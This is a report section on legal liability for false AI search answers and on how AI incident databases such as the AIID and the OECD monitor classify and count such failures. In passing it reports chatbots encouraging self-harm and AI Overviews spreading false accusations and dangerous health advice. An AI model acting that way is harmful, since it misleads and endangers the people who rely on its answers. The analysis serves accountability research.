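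A more serious risk is that true accusations would disappear too. People who have committed fraud also complain about search results, and a company that can be fined for keeping a statement but not for deleting it will tend to delete it. The Munich court's ruling adds to this pressure because it required Google to show that damaging claims were true and did not accept customer reviews as proof. Early warnings about a new scam often consist mostly of customer reviews. The women who looked up Daejon Love, the man accused of posing as a 49ers player, would have benefited from an answer that repeated other women's suspicions.

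If a newspaper falsely accuses a mayor of taking bribes and an AI Overview accurately reports the accusation, the newspaper is the obvious defendant. The Munich judges relied heavily on the fact that the overview in their case went beyond its sources. But they also held that Google had adopted the customers' complaints by rewording them, and nearly every AI Overview rewords its sources. By that reasoning, Google could be liable for faithfully paraphrasing a page even though it would not be liable for linking to it. A higher court should distinguish faithful summaries from overviews that go beyond their sources.

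Making liability depend on a complaint would avoid some of these problems. Google would not have to verify every answer in advance, but it would have to compare a disputed answer with its sources and stop the error from returning in slightly different words. This rule would have been enough to help the Munich publishers and the Aachen doctor, who both reported errors to Google and got no adequate response.

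A complaint rule would not have saved MacIsaac's concert, because the organisers acted on the answer before he could complain. People seldom search for their own name together with a crime, and the doctor in Aachen learned about his case only from a colleague. For such errors, the rule could be combined with compensation for losses the victim can prove, including losses from before the complaint. Google would then have a financial reason to check accusations of crime before showing them, but would not face claims over errors that nobody read.

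## How incident databases collect and classify these failures

Incident databases record a wider range of AI failures than lawsuits do, mostly from news reports, so that developers, researchers and regulators can learn from them. They follow the example of aviation, where shared records of accidents and close calls have helped make flying much safer.

Two of these databases have entries on many of the cases described so far. In the AI Incident Database, people choose and edit the records. In the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), software collects news articles and language models label them. The two databases also define an incident differently, so the same wrong answer can count as an incident in one and not in the other.

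### What the AI Incident Database accepts

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and the database's *About* page encourages people to do so even if they are unsure whether an event qualifies.

The page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous contributors and 93 from the next named person. It lists only two incident editors, Atherton and the executive director, Sean McGregor. Having one person add so many of the incidents probably makes the records more consistent, but it also makes the collection depend heavily on what he reads and considers important.

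The database's current guide, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an AI incident as an event that allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment, and in which an AI system is "implicated". The harm is "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not investigate whether it is true. Many incident titles therefore contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

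Editors check whether a submission describes a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate.

Incident 1251, listed on the AI Incident Database's *Google AI Overviews* page, involves a hunter in Idaho who reportedly received a citation for hunting a day early. The hunter had relied on an AI search result based on a failed proposal to change the rules. The case easily passes a test of causation, because the hunter would probably have waited a day without the false answer.

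Most wrong answers would not count as incidents because they would not meet the harm requirement. According to the guide, a chatbot's incorrect answer that nobody relies on is usually a product error or an "issue", meaning a harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". Editors normally also exclude benchmark failures and general criticism of a product from the incident collection.

An event counts as near harm only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee who stops a victim of a voice-cloning scam from sending money. If a robot's own safeguard shuts it down, the event usually does not qualify. By the same reasoning, a wrong dose in an AI Overview would count as near harm if a pharmacist stopped the patient from taking it, but probably not if the overview's own warning did.

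### Reports, incidents and variants

In this database, an incident report is one published account, such as a news article, and an incident is the event it describes. Editors file all reports on the same event under one number. A later lawsuit, apology or regulator's letter normally becomes another report under the existing number.

The editors write the incident's title and a description of about 500 characters. They date the incident to the day of the harmful event if they can, and use an article's publication date only as a last resort. They also list the system's alleged developer, its alleged deployer (whoever used or operated it), the harmed parties and the products involved.

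Keeping a separate record of each incident suits car crashes better than a search engine that makes similar mistakes many times a day. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposes classifying an incident as a variant if it involves the same AI system, the same causes and similar harms as one already in the database. For example, if facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints misidentified many Palestinians, editors would group the cases under the first one, because writing a full record for each would overwhelm them.

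Users can submit variants directly, without a news report. In principle this is a good way to record false search answers, most of which journalists never see. But a variant must itself be an incident, so a screenshot of another absurd recipe that nobody followed would not qualify under the current guide.

### Incidents 693 and 609

The AI Incident Database's main record of the May 2024 launch errors is *Incident 693*. *Incident 609* covers the earlier claim that no African country begins with K.

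| Field | Incident 693 | Incident 609 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Google AI Reportedly Delivering Confidently Incorrect and Harmful Information | Flawed AI in Google Search Reportedly Misinforms about Geography |
| Incident date | May 14, 2024 | August 16, 2023 |
| Reports | 7 | 2 |
| Alleged developer | Google | Google and ChatGPT |
| Alleged deployer | Google | Google |
| Alleged harmed parties | Google users, general public | Google users, general public |
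| Implicated system | None listed | Google AI |
| Type of risk, chosen by software | False or misleading information | False or misleading information |
| Cause, chosen by software | AI, unintentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment |

The description of Incident 693 mentions misleading health advice, a suggestion to put glue on pizza and the false claim that Barack Obama was the first Muslim US president. These answers had different causes and could have had very different consequences, but the editors treated them as one incident, the launch of a faulty feature.

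Only five of the seven reports are mainly about those errors. One, from The Verge, describes a factual mistake in Google's demonstration of a different feature, Gemini's video search. Another, from The New York Times, covers Google's decision to scale back AI Overviews, and the editors marked it as a response. No single date would fit all the errors grouped under this incident number. The listed date is the day of the conference where Google gave the video demonstration, about a week before the glue answer became famous.

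The record lists only "Google users" and the "General public" as harmed, and does not identify anyone who ate glue, followed the health advice or suffered in another way. Under the 2026 guide, editors might well classify it as an issue, because a false answer needs some consequence to qualify as an incident. They could still defend it as an incident on the grounds that it was a bounded episode that misled the public. The guide applies mainly to new and actively revised records, so older ones can follow looser standards.

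Incident 609 lists ChatGPT as a developer of Google's search engine, but ChatGPT is a product, and its maker, OpenAI, did not help build the search engine. ChatGPT only generated the text that Google's system later copied. The current guide would list ChatGPT under implicated systems. A researcher who counts incidents by developer would find ChatGPT here instead of OpenAI, and would wrongly infer that it helped make Google's product.

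The editors link the two records as similar incidents. They also link Incident 609 to a July 2026 case in which the US State Department reportedly presented an AI-generated map with wrong names on African countries. The database's text-matching software makes less useful suggestions for Incident 609, including a Wikipedia anti-vandalism bot stuck in a loop and inappropriate automatic replies in Gmail.

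### The OECD's definitions

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definition that the OECD's monitor uses. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms.

| Harm in the definition | What the OECD's notes include |
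|---|---|
| (a) "injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people" | Psychological harm and harm to mental health |
| (b) "disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure" | Financial and electoral systems, in some countries |
| (c) "violations of human rights", or "a breach of obligations under the applicable law" meant to protect "fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights" | Damage to a person's reputation, and misinformation, where they involve a breach of fundamental rights |
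| (d) "harm to property, communities or the environment" | Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation |

The OECD defines an AI hazard in the same way as an AI incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" but has not yet done so. It counts near misses as hazards, so a case in which a pharmacist saves a patient from a wrong dose would be an incident in the AI Incident Database and a hazard in the OECD's monitor.

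### How the OECD's monitor labels the news

The monitor's process is almost entirely automatic, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor selects events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as generative AI or facial recognition.

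OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small language model, removes events that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then reads a summary of each remaining event and labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The two models repeat the process for every article in the event, this time using the article's content.

If the labels differ, the event takes the most common label among its articles. In the OECD's example, the models first label an event an incident, but two of its three articles are labelled hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. If no article is labelled an incident or a hazard, the monitor drops the event.

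Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, uses up to three articles from different outlets to write a title and summary and fill in fields such as the type of harm. Software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days. The OECD warns that an article published later will probably appear as a separate event, which is a problem for stories that develop slowly, such as lawsuits.

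In the published method, no person checks the label, and the OECD states that it does not verify the articles. A majority vote can correct occasional mistakes, but it works best when the votes are independent. Here the same two models produce every vote, so if they tend to confuse possible harm with actual harm, they are likely to do so for most of the articles.

The OECD also plans to let people submit incidents, following its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources could correct or extend news reports.

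### Fourteen votes to one

The OECD's entry *Generative AI systems deliver misleading answers, risking trust and safety* (2024) shows how the voting works. It combines the May 2024 AI Overview errors with an unrelated Purdue University study, which found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. It lists 15 articles, all from Chinese-language outlets. The models labelled 14 of them incidents and one a hazard, so the OECD classified the event as an incident.

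Two of the articles report the same Purdue finding under nearly identical headlines. The model labelled one an incident because wrong code "can mislead users", and the other a hazard because the article reported no actual harm. The hazard label fits the OECD's definition better, but it lost the vote, largely because of how the model labelled articles about Google.

The list also contains three pairs of articles that have the same or nearly the same headline and appear to be copies of one text. In one pair, both copies come from the same outlet. Each copy counts as a separate vote, so a widely republished article can influence the label more than a careful article published once.

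For another article, the model counted unsafe advice about dogs in hot cars and smoking during pregnancy as harm already occurring. Google has said that screenshots of such answers were fake. The AI Incident Database also relies on public sources, so it can mistake fake answers for real ones too, but its editors are instructed to revise a record when later reporting undermines it.

### The entry on the Guardian's health cases

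On January 2, 2026, the monitor recorded the Guardian's investigation of health answers as an AI incident. A language model filled in all of the following fields in the OECD entry.

| Field | Value | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Harm types | Physical (injury), physical (death) | Poorly, since the published accounts identify no patient who was hurt or died |
| Affected stakeholders | Consumers | Loosely, since the people at risk were patients |
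| Industry | Healthcare, drugs and biotechnology | This describes the subject of the answers, not Google's business |
| Business function | Citizen/customer service | Poorly, since Google was answering searches, not helping its customers with a service |
| AI system task | Content generation | Well |
| AI principles | Accountability, safety, human wellbeing and three others | Too broad to identify a particular fault |

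The model's explanation for the incident label begins with misinformation that, according to experts, "could cause physical harm or worsen health outcomes". A few lines later, the conclusion is that "the harm is realized and ongoing", but nothing in between supports the change from possible to actual harm.

The label would be correct under part (a) of the definition if someone's health had suffered, but the entry contains no evidence that it did. Part (b) does not apply because the answers disrupted no infrastructure. Part (c) covers misinformation only where it involves a breach of fundamental rights, and there is none identified in the explanation.

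The best argument for the "incident" label is part (d) of the definition, harm to communities, because false medical advice arguably harms the public even before anyone follows it. But if publishing a falsehood counts as harm, nearly every wrong answer is an incident and the hazard category has little use. This reading also would not justify listing injury and death.

On the published evidence, "hazard" is the better label, because no case of harm is known and patients who believed the advice about fat or liver tests could plausibly be harmed. The definition includes indirect harm, and with so many users, some patients may already have been hurt, but a likely injury should not be recorded as a known one. A person who searches the monitor for AI-related deaths should not find this entry.

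### Types of risk and types of harm

The risk labels on Incidents 693 and 609 come from a scheme by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These are divided into 23 narrower categories, including "false or misleading information". A separate MIT scheme classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

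Labels for types of risk give little information about the damage a failure caused. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 770* has exactly the same MIT labels as the glue answer, but in that incident Microsoft's Copilot reportedly accused a German court reporter of crimes he had covered for his work and gave out his contact details.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, designed a scheme for classifying AI harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. CSET's earlier scheme for the AI Incident Database had a field called "Harm nearly missed?". The database shows the field's results for 100 incidents: 41 cases of actual harm, 15 near misses and 44 that were unclear or unknown.

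That field would be useful for Incident 693, which has only the MIT labels. The many unclear cases also suggest that the difficulty is partly in the news reports, which often leave out what happened to the people involved. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

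### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to apply several classification schemes to the whole AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first summarises an incident's reports, lists the harms and chooses the MIT labels. It then rates each harm's severity using only that list, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to wrong ratings.

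The tracker's severity scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in ten categories based on CSET's work. The categories include physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, but not damage to reputation, so a false accusation of a crime has to go under another category, such as civil rights, or financial loss if the victim lost money. The scores may therefore understate cases like the court reporter's.

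Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. On a five-point scale, a two-point error can separate a minor harm from a severe one. The tracker's team then ran a more formal test, reported in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer for each. The team compared eight language models' classifications with those answers.

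The two human reviewers did not agree very well either. Before their discussion, they scored 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A model that matches the human level on severity therefore meets a low standard.

Several models reached the human level on severity, risk domain and cause without any changes. On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human level on all five schemes. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time when asked repeatedly.

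This result is encouraging, but the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them, so results may be worse on other incidents. MIT plans to set aside some human-reviewed cases for future checks. The sample also contained only one incident from the misinformation domain, where many false search answers belong, so the pilot gives almost no direct evidence of how reliably the models classify such answers.

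### AIAAIC

A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), covers public disputes as well as incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that AIAAIC developed from more than 2,000 cases, with an emphasis on harm to people. The scheme includes people who never used the system that harmed them, such as the fiddler who lost a concert after someone else read a false AI Overview.

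Popchanovska and colleagues combined 9,705 entries from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor to study what companies, courts and others did after a failure. They used one news article for each entry and had a language model extract the responses. They could classify 6,893 of the entries.

The scheme separates corrections from denials, which would be useful for incidents involving search answers. Google's removal of the AI Overviews on liver tests would count as a correction, while its complaint about "incomplete screenshots" might count as a denial. But the method records what an article reported, not whether a promised change took place. Using one article per entry is also risky. For Incident 693, relying on the article about Gemini's video search would mean recording the response to a different error.

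### Similar cases, different records

The AI Incident Database's other entries on Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity vary widely in scope. Some of the entries below come from its records of an Air India crash and the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk, and from its *Perplexity* page.

| Incident | Products | What the one number covers | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 693 | AI Overviews and Gemini video search | Many errors on unrelated subjects | 7 |
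| 1097 | AI Overviews | One error, naming Airbus instead of Boeing as the maker of the crashed plane | 1 |
| 1205 | Perplexity, Grok and AI Overviews | Several false claims by different companies' products after the Kirk killing | 1 |
| 770 | Copilot | False accusations against one journalist | 3 |
| 734 | ChatGPT and other chatbots | A June 2024 audit in which chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in a third of cases | 4 |

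The database gives the Airbus mistake, a single wrong fact, its own incident number, but groups the launch errors about glue, rocks and Obama under one number. Both choices are defensible, since Airbus was an identifiable victim and the launch errors appeared together. But the number of incidents depends on how the database groups errors as well as on how often the products fail.

Incident 734 is a study rather than an event. Under the current guide, such a study would normally count as an issue unless it identified particular cases of harm. The OECD's monitor, however, regularly labels studies as incidents. For example, *AI Chatbots Spread Dangerous Medical Misinformation* (OECD, 2026) is based on research in medical journals, and *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (OECD, 2026) is based on Oumi's accuracy test.

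The entry on Oumi's test also misstates the result. Its summary gives the error rate as 9–15% of search results, but Oumi measured AI Overviews on a set of difficult test questions. Two days later, the finding appeared again in the OECD's *Google Gemini Implicated in User Suicide and Mass Misinformation, Prompts Safeguards* (2026). That entry records the error rate as part of the same incident as a user's suicide in Florida, which has led to lawsuits over the Gemini chatbot.

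The two databases also handled the fake cruise-line number differently. The AI Incident Database gave it a separate record, Incident 1187, and listed the scammers as a deployer of the AI system. This is questionable because they manipulated the answers but did not run Google or ChatGPT, though the guide's definition includes people who intentionally use a system. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) grouped the same type of fraud with publishers' loss of visitors, although these harms affect different people and the remedy for one would not help with the other.

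The OECD's *German Court Holds Google Liable for Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), which covers the false scam claims about the Munich publishers, is dated June 10, when the ruling was in the news. The false answers had appeared in January and February. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, editors would date the incident to January and add the ruling as a later report. Monthly incident charts from the two databases could therefore place the same case five months apart.

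The monitor's harm types are inconsistent too. The entry on Oumi's test lists the harm as "Public interest". In August 2026, vandals edited Wikipedia to say falsely that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had died, and Google displayed the claim. The OECD's entry, *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026), lists the harm as "Reputational", although the model's explanation is about misinformation reaching the public.

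Finding all the records on one product takes some care. The AI Incident Database lists the Idaho hunter case under "Google AI Overviews", but the Airbus error and the fake cruise number under "Google AI overview". Perplexity also has two tags. A New York Times lawsuit that includes claims of false attribution is under *Perplexity AI*, while the disinformation audit is under the other tag. Incident 693, the database's best-known case of false AI Overviews, lists no implicated system, so a search by either Google tag misses it.

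## What the incident records show and what they miss

Both databases are growing quickly. The number of entries depends partly on how many people use AI, what journalists report and how much time editors spend looking for older cases, so this growth does not necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. Very few entries are about search answers.

### Totals and trends

Editors of the AI Incident Database number incidents in the order they add them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 108 new incident numbers for November 2025 to January 2026, up from 101 in the roundup for August to October 2025. The next two roundups list 109 for February to April and 148 for May to July, a 36% increase from one quarter to the next. By the end of July 2026, the numbering had reached 1618.

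Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that reports of AI incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The number of reports in the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. But the totals for past years keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). In the winter of 2025–26, for example, editors added Incident 1336, about deepfake videos in a Delhi election of February 2020, which raised the 2020 count almost six years later.

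The OECD's monitor is much larger. It counted 92 media-reported incidents a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). By mid-September the OECD listed about 17,048 in all.

A change of method may account for part of the rise since 2022. In November 2024 the OECD replaced older machine-learning software with the language models that now label the news. It is relabelling earlier events with them, but the years will not be fully comparable until it finishes.

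The OECD also compares incidents with all the AI-related events its software finds in the news. In a January 2026 conference talk, the OECD reported that incidents were increasing but that their share of these events remained stable. A note on the OECD's website describes a fall in their share of AI news. The press seems to report more AI failures largely because it reports more about AI.

This is a useful correction, but it does not measure safety. News about AI also covers investments, elections and new products, so if companies announced twice as many data centres and nothing else changed, incidents' share of coverage would fall without any product becoming safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that attention shifts among them. A theme could lose attention because the failures stopped or because journalists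 lost interest in a familiar problem.

### How many entries concern search answers

Only one of the 256 titles in the November–January and May–July batches of the AI Incident Database names an AI search summary, though titles give only a rough count. That title belongs to Incident 1316, in which the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because of a false answer. Two more titles concern lawsuits in which The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune accuse Perplexity of false attribution as well as copyright infringement. Together, these three make up about 1% of the titles.

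The share rises to 3.5% if the count also includes six titles about general chatbots that reportedly gave false information or harmful advice, for instance on British savings rules or the Bondi Beach shooting. Atherton's commentary on the February–April batch mentions that West Midlands Police in England reportedly relied on false information from Copilot in a decision about banning visiting football fans, but it describes no false AI Overview.

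Counting by title misses some cases. The title of Incident 693, which records the glue and rocks answers, mentions "Google AI" but not search. Even a rough count from the OECD's monitor would require reading each entry, because the monitor labels the Guardian's health cases "content generation", which could also describe a deepfake.

Deepfakes made up 179 of the 346 cases logged in the AI Incident Database in 2025, according to an analysis by the news site Cybernews, reported by TechRound. Deepfake scams easily pass the database's test for harm because they usually involve a victim, a sum of money and a police report, which wrong search answers rarely do. The 1% figure therefore doesn't indicate how much of the harm from AI comes from search answers.

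### How cases get lost or distorted

Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions that a harm must meet to appear in a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause and keep a record. The record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The losses compound, so if half of the remaining cases met each condition (an invented figure), only one in 64 would reach the database.

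Wrong search answers often go unreported because a reader who believes the answer has no reason to complain. They may also be hard to document, since the same query can produce different text the next day and few people save a screenshot.

Most of the remaining cases still enter the records only after a journalist reports on them. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they happen to come across, and the OECD's monitor uses only news. The monitor therefore picked up the faulty answers on liver tests and cancer diets only after the Guardian's investigation, months after charities had noticed them.

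Journalists also prefer strange errors to dull ones. They are more likely to report advice to put glue on pizza than an AI Overview that gets a museum's opening date wrong by a year. Recent entries in the AI Incident Database include a prank order for 18,000 cups of water at a Taco Bell drive-through. The preference for strange errors is particularly unhelpful for records of search answers, because hardly anyone believes the absurd answers.

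The totals depend heavily on what the editors search for. In the May–July batch, 15 of the 148 titles concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and 14 of those are among the 25 entries in the group on political influence. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to look at local coverage and work backward. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. If he spent a month looking for false AI Overviews, the number recorded would probably jump too.

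In the previous quarter, Atherton had searched Balkan and other southeastern European news and fact-checking sites and found fake medical advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria, several of them from 2024. They had been missing from the database for more than a year, and the international press in English had presumably paid them little attention. Likewise, a false AI Overview in Croatian would be recorded only if a local journalist wrote about it and an editor then found the article.

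Reporting delays make recent trends hard to read. Only 56 of the 148 incidents in the May–July batch are dated within those three months. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average delay of 170 days between self-driving incidents and their reports. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. The database added the cancelled concert within about six weeks, but a case that comes to light through a lawsuit could take much longer.

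The amount of harm also varies widely between incidents. Incident 1269 is about a robotaxi that reportedly killed a cat, while Incident 1585 is about more than 8,000 Discord users whom the platform's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. Each counts once in a chart of incidents per month. Incident 693 also counts once, although it covers all the false answers from the 2024 launch, however many people saw them.

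The OECD's monitor often has the opposite problem, because one event can produce several entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries for 2025, but three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the issue.

Some of these distortions are now easier to see because the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page charts reporting delays and the publications behind the reports. MIT's tracker uses the same data, and MIT describes its trends as only "indicative".

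Such warnings do not always reach the public. In February 2026, Atherton wrote in a blog roundup that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian covered the blog post under the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The post may well have been right about deepfakes, but it described what editors had collected and was not designed to measure how common the fraud was.

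### Counts without a denominator

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test how well a news-based database tracks actual incidents. California requires companies testing these cars there to report every collision within ten days and the distance driven every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025.

The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the regulator recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series hardly moved together, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. Allowing for a two-month delay raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could be due to chance. The regulator's figures also shifted in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, with no matching changes in the database.

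Part of the mismatch probably arises because the database includes some incidents outside California and some with Teslas that a human was supervising. But Sean McGregor, who founded the database, co-wrote the paper, so the comparison is hard to dismiss as a rival's criticism.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the fall was not statistically significant. Checking for such a fall requires knowing how far the cars had driven.

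Search answers have no equivalent of the California reports. If they did, the incident databases would probably match those reports even less closely, because a bad search answer rarely leaves damage and witnesses the way a crash does.

A product can become safer while the number of incident entries rises. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. To estimate the real trend, they combined usage figures with data OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, and assumed that other chatbots behaved similarly.

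| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went wrong | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, the total number of bad conversations rose while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. The percentages are probably too high, because OpenAI measured its models' failures on especially challenging conversations. The trend is also uncertain. When the researchers allowed for errors in their estimates, they found only a 59% probability that use was growing while the risk per conversation was falling.

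The same thing could be happening with AI Overviews. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the share of wrong answers in Oumi's test fell from 15% to 9%. Over the same months, the two databases added two of their most serious cases, the cancelled concert and the Guardian's health examples, so someone who followed only those records would have concluded that the product was getting worse.

### What the records do well

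A single well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure is possible. The fake cruise-line number showed that criminals could reach customers through an AI answer, and the concert showed that someone can lose work because another person believed one. Accuracy tests would not have revealed either problem, since researchers choose their questions before they know what to look for. In the February–April batch, Atherton noticed a cluster of incidents in which AI agents had reportedly deleted files or databases, which many companies could then check for.

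Dated public reports also let outsiders see whether a fix lasted. The glue advice, for example, returned after Google's 2024 fixes. Engineers can turn each case into a test and run it whenever the model changes. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that he started the database because companies kept making the same mistakes without a shared record of them.

The records are less complete on how companies respond. The AI Incident Database invites developers to add official responses, but Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found very few. They argue that the news reports are more useful as evidence of how companies, governments and others react to a failure, and they analysed 962 incidents for this purpose. For search answers, the records mostly contain what Google told reporters, such as its complaint about "incomplete screenshots".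 These statements are still useful because later readers can compare them with what Google did.

Knowledgeable readers can also learn more from the records than statistical analysis reveals. Abraham and colleagues used only the database's reports to trace the arrival of the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise on California's roads and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Two of these events matched important shifts in the official collision figures. But the researchers already had those figures, so this was not a blind test.

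### Records, audits and lawsuits compared

The evidence on search answers comes mainly from incident records, systematic audits and lawsuits, and each tends to detect different failures.

| Method | Detects best | Usually misses | Yields a failure rate? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | New or striking failures that reached the news | Dull errors, and errors that nobody noticed | No | The cancelled concert |
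| Systematic audits | Ordinary errors, including plausible ones | Rare queries, and what readers did next | Yes, for the chosen queries | The check of 98,020 claims in AI Overviews |
| Lawsuits | Damage to a named person or company, and how the company handled complaints | Victims who never found out or could not afford to sue | No | The Munich publishers |

An audit would almost certainly have missed the false claim about MacIsaac. Few people search for any one musician's name, so a sample of a few thousand queries is unlikely to include his. An incident database was much more likely to record the claim because organisers cancelled a concert and newspapers reported the reason.

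The advice to pancreatic cancer patients is the reverse case. There is no known injury to sue over, and the error sounds too reasonable to spread as a joke. A test scored against criteria set by physicians could find many such errors without waiting for a patient to be harmed.

Lawsuits are slow and rare, but they can produce evidence that the other two methods cannot. A court can take sworn statements, as in Munich and Aachen, and American courts can make a company hand over internal documents. The Munich judgment also established when the publishers complained and what Google replied, which neither an audit nor an article based on a screenshot would normally include.

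Adding up the cases found by the three methods would not give the total number of errors. Some cases could be counted more than once, since one like MacIsaac's could appear in the news, in a database and in court, and thousands of errors appear in none of these.

### Proposals for better data

McGregor writes that, after eight years, companies and governments have not contributed their own incident data as he had hoped. Companies know the most about their systems' failures, but an honest internal account of a failure could help someone who sues them. Governments find it politically difficult to collect data that could make powerful companies liable.

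He recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He also points to "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which companies already collect under less threatening names. For governments, he suggests starting with security incidents, where sharing data is already normal, and extending this to other kinds of harm later.

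Starting incident reporting with security would leave out most of the problem with search answers. It might cover a criminal who plants a false telephone number, but not a misleading range for a liver test, because that involves no attacker.

McGregor also wants a "blameless" culture like aviation's, in which people report failures because they expect the reports to be used for learning, not punishment. This would probably produce more reports. But if it kept companies' records out of court, a business such as Wolf River Electric, which says it lost customers because of false answers, could be left without evidence it needs. Companies could instead share anonymised data with researchers while keeping the original records available to courts.

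In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries for lessons on how to organise AI incident reporting, which they found was not yet widely used. Mengesha and colleagues write that some harms are too private or too widespread for reports of individual incidents to capture, and they recommend using surveys and data from the companies for those harms.

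Google could supply several kinds of data, and each would answer a different question.

| Data | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI answers shown, by subject and country | The missing denominator | Contains nothing about errors |
| A random sample of queries and answers, with the retrieved pages | How often answers are wrong or unsupported, and at which step | Health and other queries can identify people |
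| A log of complaints and corrections | Whether errors return and how quickly Google acts | Leaves out errors that readers believed |
| Follow-up surveys of people who saw a wrong answer | What they believed and did | People forget, and few may reply |

The random sample would be the most useful. A log of complaints would share the main weakness of the news, because people complain about answers they recognise as wrong, such as a false claim about themselves. The patient reassured by a "normal" liver result would not appear in it. Google could protect privacy by removing personal details from the sample and letting approved researchers examine it on Google's premises.

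Better data from companies would not replace the public databases, which also depend on people outside those companies. These databases have few resources. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget, rising hosting costs and manual editing. To cover these costs, the organisation behind the AIID has begun a one-year trial of sponsorship by AI safety and compliance firms, which receive early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". These firms benefit when AI looks risky, so the editors will need to decide what counts as an incident independently of the sponsors' advice.

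## Which laws require a wrong answer to be reported

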